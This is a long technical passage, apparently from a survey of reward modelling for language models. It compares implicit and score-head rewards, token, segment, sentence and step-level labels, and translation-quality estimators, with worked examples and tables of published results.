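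Huang and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The score head's loss acts only on the score at the end-of-sequence token, while DPO's acts on every token. DPO has an extra setting, $\beta$, which they fixed at 0.05. DPO may also be harder to optimise, because adjusting a few weights in a score head can change a reward greatly, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

The last two reasons are closely related. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reward difference of 1 requires a difference of 20 in the log-ratios. The median summary is about 30 tokens long, so if the change is spread evenly over the tokens of both summaries in a pair, each token's probability must rise or fall by a factor of about 1.4. A larger $\beta$ would require smaller changes. Huang and colleagues didn't tune $\beta$ or the learning rate separately for DPO, so some of the gap could come from settings that suited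 the score head better.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* gives stronger evidence that the wording of responses matters. In one experiment, models learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Models with score heads and models with implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the score heads still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing. This happens because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place, and paraphrases use many of those other words. Training can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrased good answer and raise that of a paraphrased bad one.

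The same study tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on realistic data. After training on general conversations, score heads were more accurate on familiar data and usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses. Implicit rewards did as well or better on maths and code, which were unfamiliar. The study also rules out the explanation that implicit reward models struggle because they have to learn to write good responses as well as judge them. In a task of recognising routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, the implicit reward models were 99.3% accurate, against 98.0% for score heads, even though they couldn't produce a single correct route themselves.

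In Nikulkov's comparison with ImplicitPRM, the score head also did better at scoring whole responses. However, in the HAF-RM experiments with Mistral backbones, DPO alone did better on familiar data.

The translation results suggest that implicit rewards work best for comparing responses with the same opening. On such pairs, the better of the two implicit models that Feng and colleagues trained was 86.3% accurate, compared with 81.5% for a larger general-purpose reward model with a score head. On arbitrary pairs, the implicit model's accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 75.6% for the larger model. Tokens in a shared opening have identical scores, which cancel, while in arbitrary pairs every difference in wording affects the totals. The implicit model had also trained on pairs with shared openings, so arbitrary pairs were less like its training data. Guided generation always compares candidates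 that follow the same text, so it avoids arbitrary pairs.

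## What do labels on individual words, sentences and steps add?

Local labels show where in a response the quality changes, which labels on whole responses don't show, no matter how many are collected. Policies trained on rewards from local labels usually outperform policies trained on a single final score. But most of these experiments also changed the training data or the type of reward model, and researchers who tried to separate the effects of these changes got conflicting results about which mattered.

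### People mark the errors

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark errors in long answers to factual questions. Each question came with passages containing the necessary information. Annotators marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and checked the rest for facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support. They also noted what the answer as a whole left out.

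When two people annotated the same 300 answers, they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a clause was irrelevant or a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore turned the marked spans into labels on larger segments: clauses for relevance, sentences for facts and the whole answer for completeness.

Each kind of error has its own reward model. The relevance and factuality models classify every segment, giving +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". The completeness model gives one score per answer and learns from pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The local and whole-response signals meet only when the policy trains, in the reward for token $t$:

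$$r_t = \sum_k w_k \sum_j \mathbf{1}[t = T_j^k]\, R_k(x, y, j) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

$R_k(x, y, j)$ is the output of reward model $k$ for segment $j$, $T_j^k$ is the last token of that segment, and $w_k$ is the model's weight. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

For example, a policy is asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. Its first sentence, that boiling takes longer there, is false, and its second, that water boils at a lower temperature there, is true. The last token of the false sentence gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the last token of the true one gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, plus the weighted completeness score. An ordinary reward model would give one score for both sentences together.

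The comparison policy trained on an ordinary reward model, which learned from the same annotators' preferences between whole answers. Annotators found the fine-grained policy's answer more complete on 19.5% of 200 test questions and less complete on 9.5%. The fine-grained policy also made fewer errors of relevance and fact. Overall, though, annotators preferred its answer only 30.5% of the time and the other policy's 24.5%. On 200 questions that would be 61 against 49, a gap that chance could easily produce.

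The ordinary reward model was also a weak baseline, since it picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs. The completeness model was right in 70.9% of its own pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge one specific quality more consistently than overall quality.

The relative weights of the reward models have a large effect. The table shows what happened when only the weight on relevance changed, as scored by the reward models themselves.

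| Weight on relevance | Clauses without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

A policy that copies more from the passages makes fewer factual errors and omits less, but it also includes more irrelevant material. Without a relevance model, the average length on the development questions rose from 102 to 179. So even with local labels, someone still has to make an overall judgement about how much an irrelevant clause matters compared with a false sentence.

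In a separate experiment on toxic text, Wu and colleagues tested the placement of the reward without any new labels. They ran an existing toxicity classifier after each sentence and rewarded the policy for any fall in the toxicity score. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the same total as a single reward at the end, the negative of the final toxicity score. Yet average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards, and only to 0.130 with the single reward. The outputs were at most 48 tokens long, so the experiment gives little evidence about long responses.

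### A model edits the worse response

Another way to get local labels is to have a language model repair the worse of two responses with as few changes as possible. For example, the model might change "Obviously water boils at 90 degrees" to "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius", where each word counts as one token.

A program then finds the smallest set of deletions, substitutions and additions that turns the first version into the second. If capital letters are ignored, there are three edits: delete "obviously", replace "90" with "100", and add "Celsius". Tokens the editor deleted or replaced get a negative label, tokens it introduced get a positive label, and the rest are neutral.

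| Version | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse response | obviously, 90 | water, boils, at, degrees | none |
| Edited response | none | water, boils, at, degrees | 100, Celsius |

*TLCR* (2024), whose name stands for token-level continuous reward, trains a classifier on such labels. GPT-4 does the editing and sees the preferred response as a guide. The classifier outputs a probability $D_t$ that token $t$ is positive, and its loss is

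$$\ell_t = -p_t \log D_t - (1 - p_t)\log(1 - D_t),$$

where $p_t$ is 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative tokens and 0.5 for neutral ones. The reward for the token is $2D_t - 1$. If the classifier gives "90" a probability of 0.05, the reward is −0.9, and a neutral token with a probability of 0.5 gets 0. People's preference between the two whole responses enters only through GPT-4's edits, because PPO receives the token rewards and no final score.

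The policies in this experiment started from Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 rated their answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench from 1 to 10.

| Reward used in PPO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| One score per response, original preference pairs | 4.68 |
| One score per response, worse responses paired with their edits | 4.21 |
| Token rewards fixed at +1, 0 or −1 | 4.89 |
| Token rewards from the classifier's confidence | 5.04 |

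The edited pairs alone made results worse, so the gain must come from the token labels and the way PPO used them. Five annotators who compared four policies on 100 prompts also preferred *TLCR*, giving it 45% of their votes. The classifier was 81.4% accurate on held-out labels, but those labels also came from GPT-4's edits, so the figure measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, reached almost the opposite result. They had Claude 2 edit the worse response in each pair, discarded the original preferred response, and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to the average token score of each version. No token has a label of its own. If both versions have $T$ tokens and the unchanged tokens keep their scores, those scores cancel and the loss becomes

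$$L \approx -\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in \text{new}} r_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \in \text{old}} r_t\right),$$

where "new" means the tokens that the editor introduced and "old" means those it removed. In the boiling-water example, only four tokens would affect the loss. The cancellation is exact for tokens before the first edit. Later tokens follow different text in the two versions, so their scores can differ.

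This policy won 51.6% of comparisons with a reference model, while a policy trained with an ordinary reward model won 46.5%. But a policy trained on the edited pairs with one score per response won 51.2%. That 0.4-point difference is well within the margin of error of 1.8 points on each figure, so the token-level reward had no measurable effect on the win rate beyond that of the data, although Xu and colleagues report that it halved PPO's training time. The gain from the data is also uncertain, because they took the 46.5% from earlier work.

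The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether edited pairs help a reward model that gives one score. In both, the editing model or one from the same family judged the final policies, and it may have favoured its own style. The human votes in the *TLCR* experiment are the best evidence that this bias doesn't explain all of that experiment's gain.

### A reward model that writes the correction

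Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, needed no outside editor. Their reward model reads a prompt and a response and writes out a better response. It trains on ordinary preference pairs with the loss

$$L = -\log P(y_c \mid x, y_r) - \log P(y_c \mid x, y_c).$$

The model learns to produce the chosen response whether its input is the rejected response or the chosen one. Human preferences determine which response is the target, but the training signal comes from every token of that response.

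To score a policy's response, the reward model first writes a corrected version. Each token in the response gets +1 until the two versions diverge. From there on, the reward model predicts each next token from the policy's text so far, and the policy's token gets 0 if it matches the prediction and −1 if it doesn't. If the policy writes "Water boils at 90 degrees" and the corrected version has "100", the first three words get +1 each, "90" gets −1, and "degrees" gets 0 if the reward model also predicts it. The wrong answer therefore totals +2, so the sum can be misleading even when the token rewards correctly identify the error.

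The scores also depend on a single correction, so a good response that uses different words from the correction gets −1 on many harmless tokens. Minimal edits reduce this problem, but the pairs here were ordinary preference data, in which the chosen response may share little text with the rejected one.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies with policies trained on an ordinary reward model, across three tasks and two model sizes. Policies trained with token rewards won 76.9% of comparisons on average. Policies that instead received the sum of those rewards at the end of the response won 73.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the change in the reward model's training rather than from giving a reward at each token.

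Placement mattered more on one task, where the policy learned to answer dangerous questions safely. Ordinary PPO lowered a separate helpfulness score for the 7-billion-parameter model from −2.65 to −12.23, because the policy refused too often. The summed rewards lowered it to −8.22, and the token rewards only to −4.03. The policy with token rewards was also the safest of the three.

Both ways of scoring tokens need positive and negative rewards. The *TLCR* policy wrote longer responses when it received only positive rewards, because longer responses collected more of them, and shorter responses when it received only negative rewards. With only negative rewards, Zhou and colleagues' smaller model produced empty responses 68.5% of the time and their larger model did so 86% of the time.

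### Labels on the steps of a solution

The step labels for a process reward model can come from people, from sampled continuations or from a judge model.

Lightman and colleagues had people rate each step of a maths solution as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral rating covers steps that are hard to classify, such as one that is technically valid but misleading. To rank solutions, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. Multiplying penalises long solutions, because thirty steps at 0.98 each multiply to only 0.55. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this penalty but ignores every other weak step.

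In "Let's Verify Step by Step", a process reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems from MATH, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model, when each chose among 1,860 solutions per problem. The two models had different training sets, but a more controlled comparison of smaller models also favoured step labels.

*Math-Shepherd* replaced human labellers with sampling. A language model continues the solution several times from the end of each step, and the step is labelled good if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. Alternatively, the label can be the share of continuations that succeed. Both labels measure the model's chance of reaching the answer from that step, not whether the step is correct. In the lamp example, the policy still reaches the right total 5% of the time after its mistake. With eight continuations, the chance that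 at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%, so the wrong step would be labelled good about a third of the time. A correct first step on a problem that the model solves 5% of the time would be labelled bad about two thirds of the time. Some continuations also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

A judge model reads the solution and identifies the first wrong step. It doesn't need a known answer, and it can recognise a sound step even on a problem that the policy can't finish. But it can miss the same subtle errors as the model that wrote the solution, and averaging many verdicts from one judge doesn't remove its consistent mistakes.

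Since sampling and judging tend to fail in different ways, developers can combine them. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, from January 2025, on solutions where both methods agreed on the location of the first error. They did best of the step-labelled models in Nikulkov's 2026 comparison on ProcessBench, where the larger one scored 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored higher, at 87.9, in the benchmark's original tests in December 2024, by reading each solution and reasoning about it. A process reward model needs much less computation, because it scores every step in one pass without generating text.

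### One model for word labels and sentence scores

Machine translation offers the most direct test of joint training, because people have labelled both words and whole sentences for years. CometKiwi estimates the quality of a translation from the source text and the translation alone. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, trained one backbone with two output layers. One gives the sentence a score $\hat{y}$, and the other labels each word as OK or BAD. The loss is

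$$L = \lambda_s\, \frac{1}{2}(y - \hat{y})^2 - \lambda_w\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{y_i} \log p(y_i),$$

where $y$ is the human score, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of word $i$, and $\alpha_{y_i}$ adjusts for how rare that label is. Unlike the reward models in earlier sections, the backbone reads text in both directions, so the vector for each word reflects the whole translation.

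The table compares training with one loss and with both. It gives Spearman's rank correlation with human scores for sentence scores, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels, for word labels. InfoXLM and RemBERT are different backbones.

| What the model predicts | Its own loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence scores, InfoXLM | 0.635 | 0.637 |
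| Sentence scores, RemBERT | 0.632 | 0.638 |
| Sentence scores that experts derived from marked errors | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| Word labels from corrected translations, InfoXLM | 0.337 | 0.363 |

Training on word labels improved the model's sentence scores only slightly, while training on sentence scores gave a larger improvement in predicting word labels. Rei and colleagues suspect a mismatch in the training data, since the word labels came from translators' corrections and most of the sentence scores came from people rating overall quality from 0 to 100. Word labels helped more where the sentence scores were based on errors that people had marked, although those results varied a lot between runs.

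Results for the next version were also mixed. In *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) found joint training useful for word labels from corrected translations. But for word labels from experts' error annotations, they set the weight on the sentence loss to zero.

*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) extended the word labels to four levels: no error, minor, major and critical. It replaced the two weights with $1 - \lambda$ for the sentence loss and $\lambda$ for the word loss, and changed $\lambda$ during training. The model was trained first on about a million sentence scores with $\lambda = 0$, then on 176,000 translations with marked errors at $\lambda = 0.983$, and finally on about 25,000 carefully annotated ones at $\lambda = 0.055$. The last stage was meant to restore any accuracy on sentence scores lost in the middle stage.

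Guerreiro and colleagues chose the two nonzero weights with an automated search of just over 20 trials. They report only the winning values, so their work doesn't show how sensitive the results are to $\lambda$. The shift in emphasis is also smaller than the weights imply, because the two losses have different scales. Suppose a 20-word translation has one wrong word, a major error, and the model's sentence score is off by 0.1. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 for the wrong word and 0.95 for each of the others. With the published label weights, the sentence loss is 0.010 and the word loss is 0.021. At $\lambda = 0.055$, the sentence term is then about 8 times the word term, although its weight is 17 times as large.

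Joint training isn't the only way to get good results. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe Google's more recent system, which uses separate models for sentence scores and error spans. Its span model was competitive with xCOMET.

### Do local errors add up to an overall judgement?

Translation also allows a direct test of whether a list of errors can replace an overall score. xCOMET can compute a score from its own word labels by charging 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one:

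$$\hat{y}_{\text{errors}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{25 - (c_{\text{minor}} + 5c_{\text{major}} + 10c_{\text{critical}})}{25}\right).$$

Two minor errors and one major error carry a total penalty of 7 points, which gives a score of 0.72. For the larger xCOMET model, scores computed this way had a correlation of 0.525 with human scores, and the correlation rose to 0.609 for the model's full score, which combines them with its direct predictions.

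The shortfall must come mostly from imperfect detection rather than from adding up errors, because the human scores in the test were themselves sums of penalties for marked errors. The model's error spans matched the human ones with an F1 score of only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing a label for each word also discards uncertainty. A word with a 40% chance of being wrong counts as fully correct, whereas a direct sentence score can take the doubt into account. These mistakes matter less when scores are averaged over many sentences. The error-based score identified the better of two translation systems 81.0% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the full score.

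The objection is stronger for open-ended responses. In the altitude example, the segment rewards for relevance and facts add up to 0.6, even though the sentence that answers the question is false. A proof with one wrong step fails however good the other steps are, and an answer can be useless because its true, relevant sentences are in the wrong order. One reply is to keep a score for the whole response alongside the local ones, as Wu and colleagues did for completeness. Another is that the total matters less than the differences between tokens, since a negative reward on the false sentence still discourages the policy from writing it. That works only if writing the false sentence doesn't lead to other rewards that outweigh the penalty.

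The size of each penalty also needs tuning. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) turned xCOMET's labels into token rewards for training translation models. They found the standard penalties unsuitable for this and set their own.

### Cost, disagreement and the editor's ability

Local labels don't have to take more work than preferences. In the question-answering experiment, marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers to a question in pairs. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. Step labels are more demanding, because the labeller has to follow the mathematics. Sampling continuations replaces that work with computation, and using a model to make edits requires one generated response per pair.

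Disagreement between annotators is a good reason not to label single words. People who can't agree where an irrelevant passage begins may still agree that a clause is irrelevant. Wu and colleagues found higher agreement on each of their error types than on which answer was better overall. Labels on larger segments are less precise, but people can reproduce them. Edits by a model show no disagreement only because one editor makes every choice, and a second editor might have kept "obviously" and left out "Celsius".

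The most serious objection to deriving labels from edits is that the editor's ability limits their accuracy. If the editor can't detect that "water boils at 90 degrees" is false, the error stays in the text and gets a neutral label. Showing the editor the preferred response, as in *TLCR*, helps when that response contains the correct fact, but not when both responses share the error.

A policy can still become better than the corrections it learned from. Zhou and colleagues compared their trained policies' responses with the starting model's responses after the reward model had corrected them. The policies won 73% to 82% of these comparisons. This does not show that a policy can learn to avoid errors that the reward model never detects. For those errors, training needs evidence from outside the reward model, such as a known answer, a source document or a person who can recognize the error.

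## Is a token too small a unit to score?

A token is probably too small a unit to score for conversation and general instructions. In the most direct comparison so far, policies trained on scores for short phrases did better on three chat benchmarks than policies trained on token scores. On grade-school maths, where one wrong digit makes an answer wrong, token scores did just as well. The training data also limit what a reward model can learn about any small unit, because a model can predict most labels in common preference datasets from the first half of each response.

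### What part of a word is worth

Tokenisers build their vocabularies from frequent strings of characters, which often aren't meaningful units. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, including "Brit", "ce", "cod" and "redd". The contribution of such a token depends on the tokens that follow, which a backbone that reads from left to right can't see. The paper argues that a phrase is a more natural unit of language than a token, and easier to credit or blame.

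This objection is stronger against a score meant to judge the token than against one that forecasts the final verdict. A forecast after "cod" is well defined but can still be noisy, and measuring changes over longer stretches removes some of the noise. Suppose the forecast is 1.0 before a three-token word and then 2.4, 0.3 and 1.2 after its tokens. The tokens get large credits of 1.4, −2.1 and 0.9, while the word as a whole gets only 0.2. The word's credit is the last forecast minus the first, so errors in the two middle forecasts cancel.

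However, a single token can determine whether a text is good. In "Water boils at 90 degrees", only the number is wrong, and deleting "not" from "This drug is not safe for children" could be fatal. If a ten-token segment contains one such mistake and gets a reward of −1, splitting the reward evenly gives −0.1 to each token, including the nine harmless ones. Over many responses, the harmless tokens will also appear in good segments, so the policy can still learn which token was at fault, but it needs more examples.

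### Cutting where the model is unsure

Yin and colleagues cut text at points where a language model finds the next token hard to predict. They measure this with entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_{\text{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model that training starts from. Token $i$ begins a new segment if the entropy $H_i$ exceeds a cutoff, usually 1.75. With natural logarithms, five equally likely next tokens give an entropy of 1.61 and six give 1.79, so the cutoff corresponds to roughly six equally likely next tokens. After "the Four Noble", the word "Truths" is almost certain, so it stays in the same segment.

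Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, which isn't the same as importance. If a model assigns high probability to "90" as the boiling point of water in Celsius, splitting the text where entropy is high won't put a boundary before that error, but it may well put one before a choice between "Sure" and "Certainly".

A fixed cutoff can also produce very short segments when several uncertain tokens come close together. *PRPO* (2026), a method for training models to reason, instead cuts at a set number of entropy spikes that are at least a minimum distance apart, and has a process reward model score each segment. It segments this way because many models don't reliably mark where one reasoning step ends. *HISPO* (2026) also cuts at spaced peaks, after smoothing the entropy curve, but uses the segments to control the size of policy updates. If the policy supplies the entropy, the cuts can move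 as training makes the policy more confident. *PRPO* cites evidence that the most uncertain tokens tend to become more uncertain during training, which would keep the peaks visible. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by using the starting model to make all the cuts.

### Fitting segment scores to preferences

The reward model gives a score at the end of each segment, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the average segment score of the chosen response with that of the rejected one. Individual segments have no labels, so many sets of segment scores fit the same preference labels, as with token scores. If the average is fixed, a 300-token response has 299 token scores that can vary freely, but only 19 segment scores that can if it has 20 segments. The average also gives each segment equal weight, so a token in a two-token segment counts ten times as much as one in a twenty-token segment.

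The policy then trains with PPO on the sum of the segment scores, and the scale of those scores turned out to be critical. Opening segments are often greetings, which say little and score low. If training compares them with the average for all segments, it punishes the policy for being polite. Yin and colleagues therefore estimated the usual mean and spread at each relative position $p$ in a response, from just above 0 to 1 at the end, with functions of the form

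$$\text{Mean}(p) = w \log p + b.$$

With $w = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, for example, the expected score is −0.15 a tenth of the way through and 1 at the end, so an opening phrase that scores 0 is slightly better than usual for its position. The method subtracts the expected score from each segment's score, divides by the expected spread, and splits the result evenly among the segment's tokens.

### Tokens, segments and whole responses compared

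Yin and colleagues trained policies from three starting models. The whole-response reward model uses the same program with a cutoff of 1,000, which no token reaches, and the token-level one uses a cutoff of 0, so little besides the unit differs between the models. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, and then on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries. Language models judged the responses on both benchmarks.

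| Starting model | Before PPO | Whole response | Token | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini Instruct, 3.8B | 18.89 / 25.1 | 27.05 / 31.3 | 27.82 / 27.2 | 31.05 / 34.0 |
| Phi3.1-mini, 3.8B | 14.93 / 14.5 | 19.39 / 19.5 | 22.48 / 23.2 | 26.19 / 28.5 |
| Llama-3, 8B | 16.31 / 10.4 | 21.20 / 18.7 | 23.84 / 26.0 | 25.11 / 30.4 |

The segment policies scored highest in every comparison, including MT-Bench, where they led the token policies by only 0.02 to 0.07 points on a ten-point scale. Their 1.27-point lead over tokens on Llama in AlpacaEval 2 could be chance, because the benchmark has 805 prompts and a win rate of 25% therefore has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Length may explain some of the lead on Arena-Hard, since the figures aren't adjusted for it and the segment policies from the two Phi models wrote about 60 tokens more per answer than the token policies. On Llama, however,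 the two policies' answers were almost equally long (616 and 622 tokens), and the segment policy still led by 4.4 points.

Two hybrid policies, both trained from Phi3-mini Instruct, suggest where the gain comes from. One used the segment reward model but received only its average score, at the end of the response. It reached 27.15 on AlpacaEval 2, almost exactly the same as the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The benefit therefore seems to come from giving rewards during the response rather than from better judgements of whole responses. The other hybrid received a score from an ordinary reward model at the end of each segment. It fell to 14.39, worse than before training, and its answers shrank to a third of the usual length. One would expect this if ordinary training puts almost no constraint on the scores of unfinished text.

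The main caveat is that the segment policy's score depends heavily on the scaling. When Yin and colleagues replaced their position-dependent scaling with a single mean and spread, or used no scaling, the segment policy scored between 17.34 and 20.30 on AlpacaEval 2, far below the whole-response policy. They don't state which scaling they used for the token-level policy. If it suited token scores less well than segment scores, part of the segments' lead comes from the scaling rather than the unit.

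How a segment's reward was distributed among its tokens also mattered. Putting the whole reward on one token per segment scored 25.98 on AlpacaEval 2 and produced longer answers, but it raised the Arena-Hard score to 39.1, the best of any variant. Repeating the full reward on every token scored 26.34 on AlpacaEval 2 and produced much shorter answers. Yin and colleagues found very negative scores in some long responses, and repeating a score on every token multiplies it by the segment's length.

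Cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25, which produced segments averaging 10 to 22 tokens, gave stronger policies than a cutoff of 1.5. Yin and colleagues equate these lengths with about three to seven words, which looks too low because most common English words take only one or two tokens.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du et al., 2025) studies a setting where each segment gets its own feedback. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reward lost during learning fell exponentially as the number of segments grew. When the feedback was the sum of the rewards in each segment, more segments made little difference. The contrast may arise because a yes-or-no verdict carries little information when its outcome is nearly certain. Under a Bradley-Terry-style rule, a total reward of 8 produces a "yes" 99.97% of the time, while eight separate segments worth 1 each produce one 73% of the time, so their verdicts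 reveal much more about the rewards. But splitting a response that has only one label adds no verdicts, so this result supports collecting labels for individual segments more than inferring segment scores from preferences.

### Scoring sentences

A sentence-level reward model from 2025 takes a sentence's score to be the difference between the model's output at its end and at its start. An attention mechanism then weights the sentences and combines their scores into one score for the response, which trains with the Bradley-Terry loss on ordinary preference pairs. If $v_k$ is the output after sentence $k$ and $a_k$ is the weight of that sentence, the combined score is

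$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k (v_k - v_{k-1}).$$

If every weight were 1, this would be an ordinary reward model, because the sum would reduce to $v_K - v_0$, and $v_0$ depends only on the prompt and so has no effect on the loss. Suppose the outputs are 0, 1, −1 and 2, so that the three sentences score 1, −2 and 3. With weights of 1, the response scores 2. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it scores −0.4, because the bad middle sentence has the largest weight.

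This model beat a whole-response reward model by 2.7% on RewardBench, and policies trained with it beat all the baselines on AlpacaEval. The weights are learned from the same preference labels as the scores, so they indicate which sentences help to predict a verdict, which may not be the ones the labeller cared about.

Yin and colleagues had less success with sentence-level scoring. Their sentence-level policy scored 25.56 on AlpacaEval 2, below the whole-response policy, and wrote the longest answers. But they split text at commas, colons and semicolons as well as full stops, so many of these "sentences" were only clauses, perhaps no longer than their entropy segments. Where they split the text, or how they scaled the sentence scores, may therefore explain the result better than the size of the unit.

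### Most of the signal comes early

Small units are only as informative as the labels behind them. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of all the responses in preference datasets, trained reward models on what was left, and tested them on RewardBench. All the models had the same 2-billion-parameter backbone. People wrote the responses in the last dataset, SHP.

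| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Training on half of each response worked about as well as training on all of it, and sometimes better. DPO gave a similar result. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 24.90% when trained on full responses and 25.19% when trained on only the first half. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.13%, which was no better than before training.

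The overall figures hide large shifts, though. Training on 40% of each Skywork response raised accuracy on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4%. The improvement with RLHFlow data came entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7% when training used only the first half of each response. The second half of a proof or program presumably matters, so full-length training had probably taught the model a habit that hurts on maths and code, such as a preference for a certain style.

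Qi and colleagues also found that a DPO-trained model's next-token probabilities differed most from its reference model's at the start of a response, and that the difference then declined. When the trained model wrote only the opening and the reference model wrote the rest, the balance between reward and drift from the reference model was better than when the two models were blended throughout.

### A fact about quality or a flaw in the data?

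Part of the explanation is that the start of a response often indicates how good the whole will be. If a model is asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger and begins with the wrong number, it has already failed, and the rest of its response only defends the mistake. Writers who open well also tend to continue well. The result on SHP suggests that this pattern also holds for text written by people. The pattern is also consistent with the high accuracy of Nikulkov's larger TCRM models halfway through a response.

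But the opening of a response can predict the verdict without causing it. If two different models wrote a pair of responses, the first few sentences may reveal which model wrote which, and that may be enough to guess the winner. Cutting each response to the same percentage of its length also keeps the longer response longer, so a reward model can still use length as a cue.

The flaw is that such datasets seem to contain few late errors. In the lamp example, the first step is correct and the error comes later, so training on only the first step lowers the score of correct text. This does little harm when such pairs are rare, but a reward model then has few late errors to learn from. Its segment and token scores near the end of a response therefore rest on weak evidence, however finely it divides the text. Qi and colleagues warn that truncated training may improve benchmark results while moving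 models further from what people value.

A more precise test would use pairs of responses that share an opening and differ only near the end. A model trained on truncated responses could learn nothing from these pairs, and the accuracy of models trained on full responses would measure how well they judge late text.

### Which unit suits which task

For chat, segments of roughly 10 to 20 tokens give the best results, provided that training scales their rewards by position. For maths, finer units look at least as good. Yin and colleagues tested the Phi3-mini policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but had trained them on general prompts.

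| Unit of reward | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Token | 87.3 |
| Segment | 86.7 |
| Sentence | 84.1 |
| Starting model, before PPO | 81.6 |
| Whole response | 77.8 |

The difference between scoring tokens and scoring segments is small enough to be due to chance, but both did far better than a single final score, which made the policy worse at maths than it was before training. *Segment Policy Optimization* favours segments even for reasoning. It argues that token-level methods such as PPO depend on a value model that is hard to train accurately, while a single final reward assigns credit too coarsely.

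Other tasks determine the unit in advance. A reward model that guides generation has to compare candidate tokens, so it needs token scores. When people supply the labels, clauses and sentences work better because annotators can mark them more reliably than single words. Judging whether a response is consistent and complete still requires a score for the whole response.

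## How are padding and prompt tokens kept out of the scores and the losses?

Reward model code keeps padding and prompt tokens out of the scores and losses with an attention mask, a loss mask and a rule for finding the last real token of each text. Every method described so far depends on these mechanisms, whether it scores tokens, segments or whole responses. Mistakes in them usually produce plausible but wrong numbers and rarely stop the program. Transformers, the library that most open reward models use, still contained one such mistake in June 2026.

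### One batch, padded two ways

A graphics processor handles many texts at once, as a rectangular array with one text per row. Because texts differ in length, the program fills out the shorter ones with extra tokens, called padding. For example, a prompt might consist of tokens number 21 and 22 and have two responses. Response A is 31, 32, 33 and response B is 41, each followed by the EOS token, 2. The padding token is 0.

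| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 22 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 2 |
| B, padded on the right | 21 | 22 | 41 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention mask for that row | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, padded on the left | 0 | 0 | 21 | 22 | 41 | 2 |
| Attention mask for that row | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

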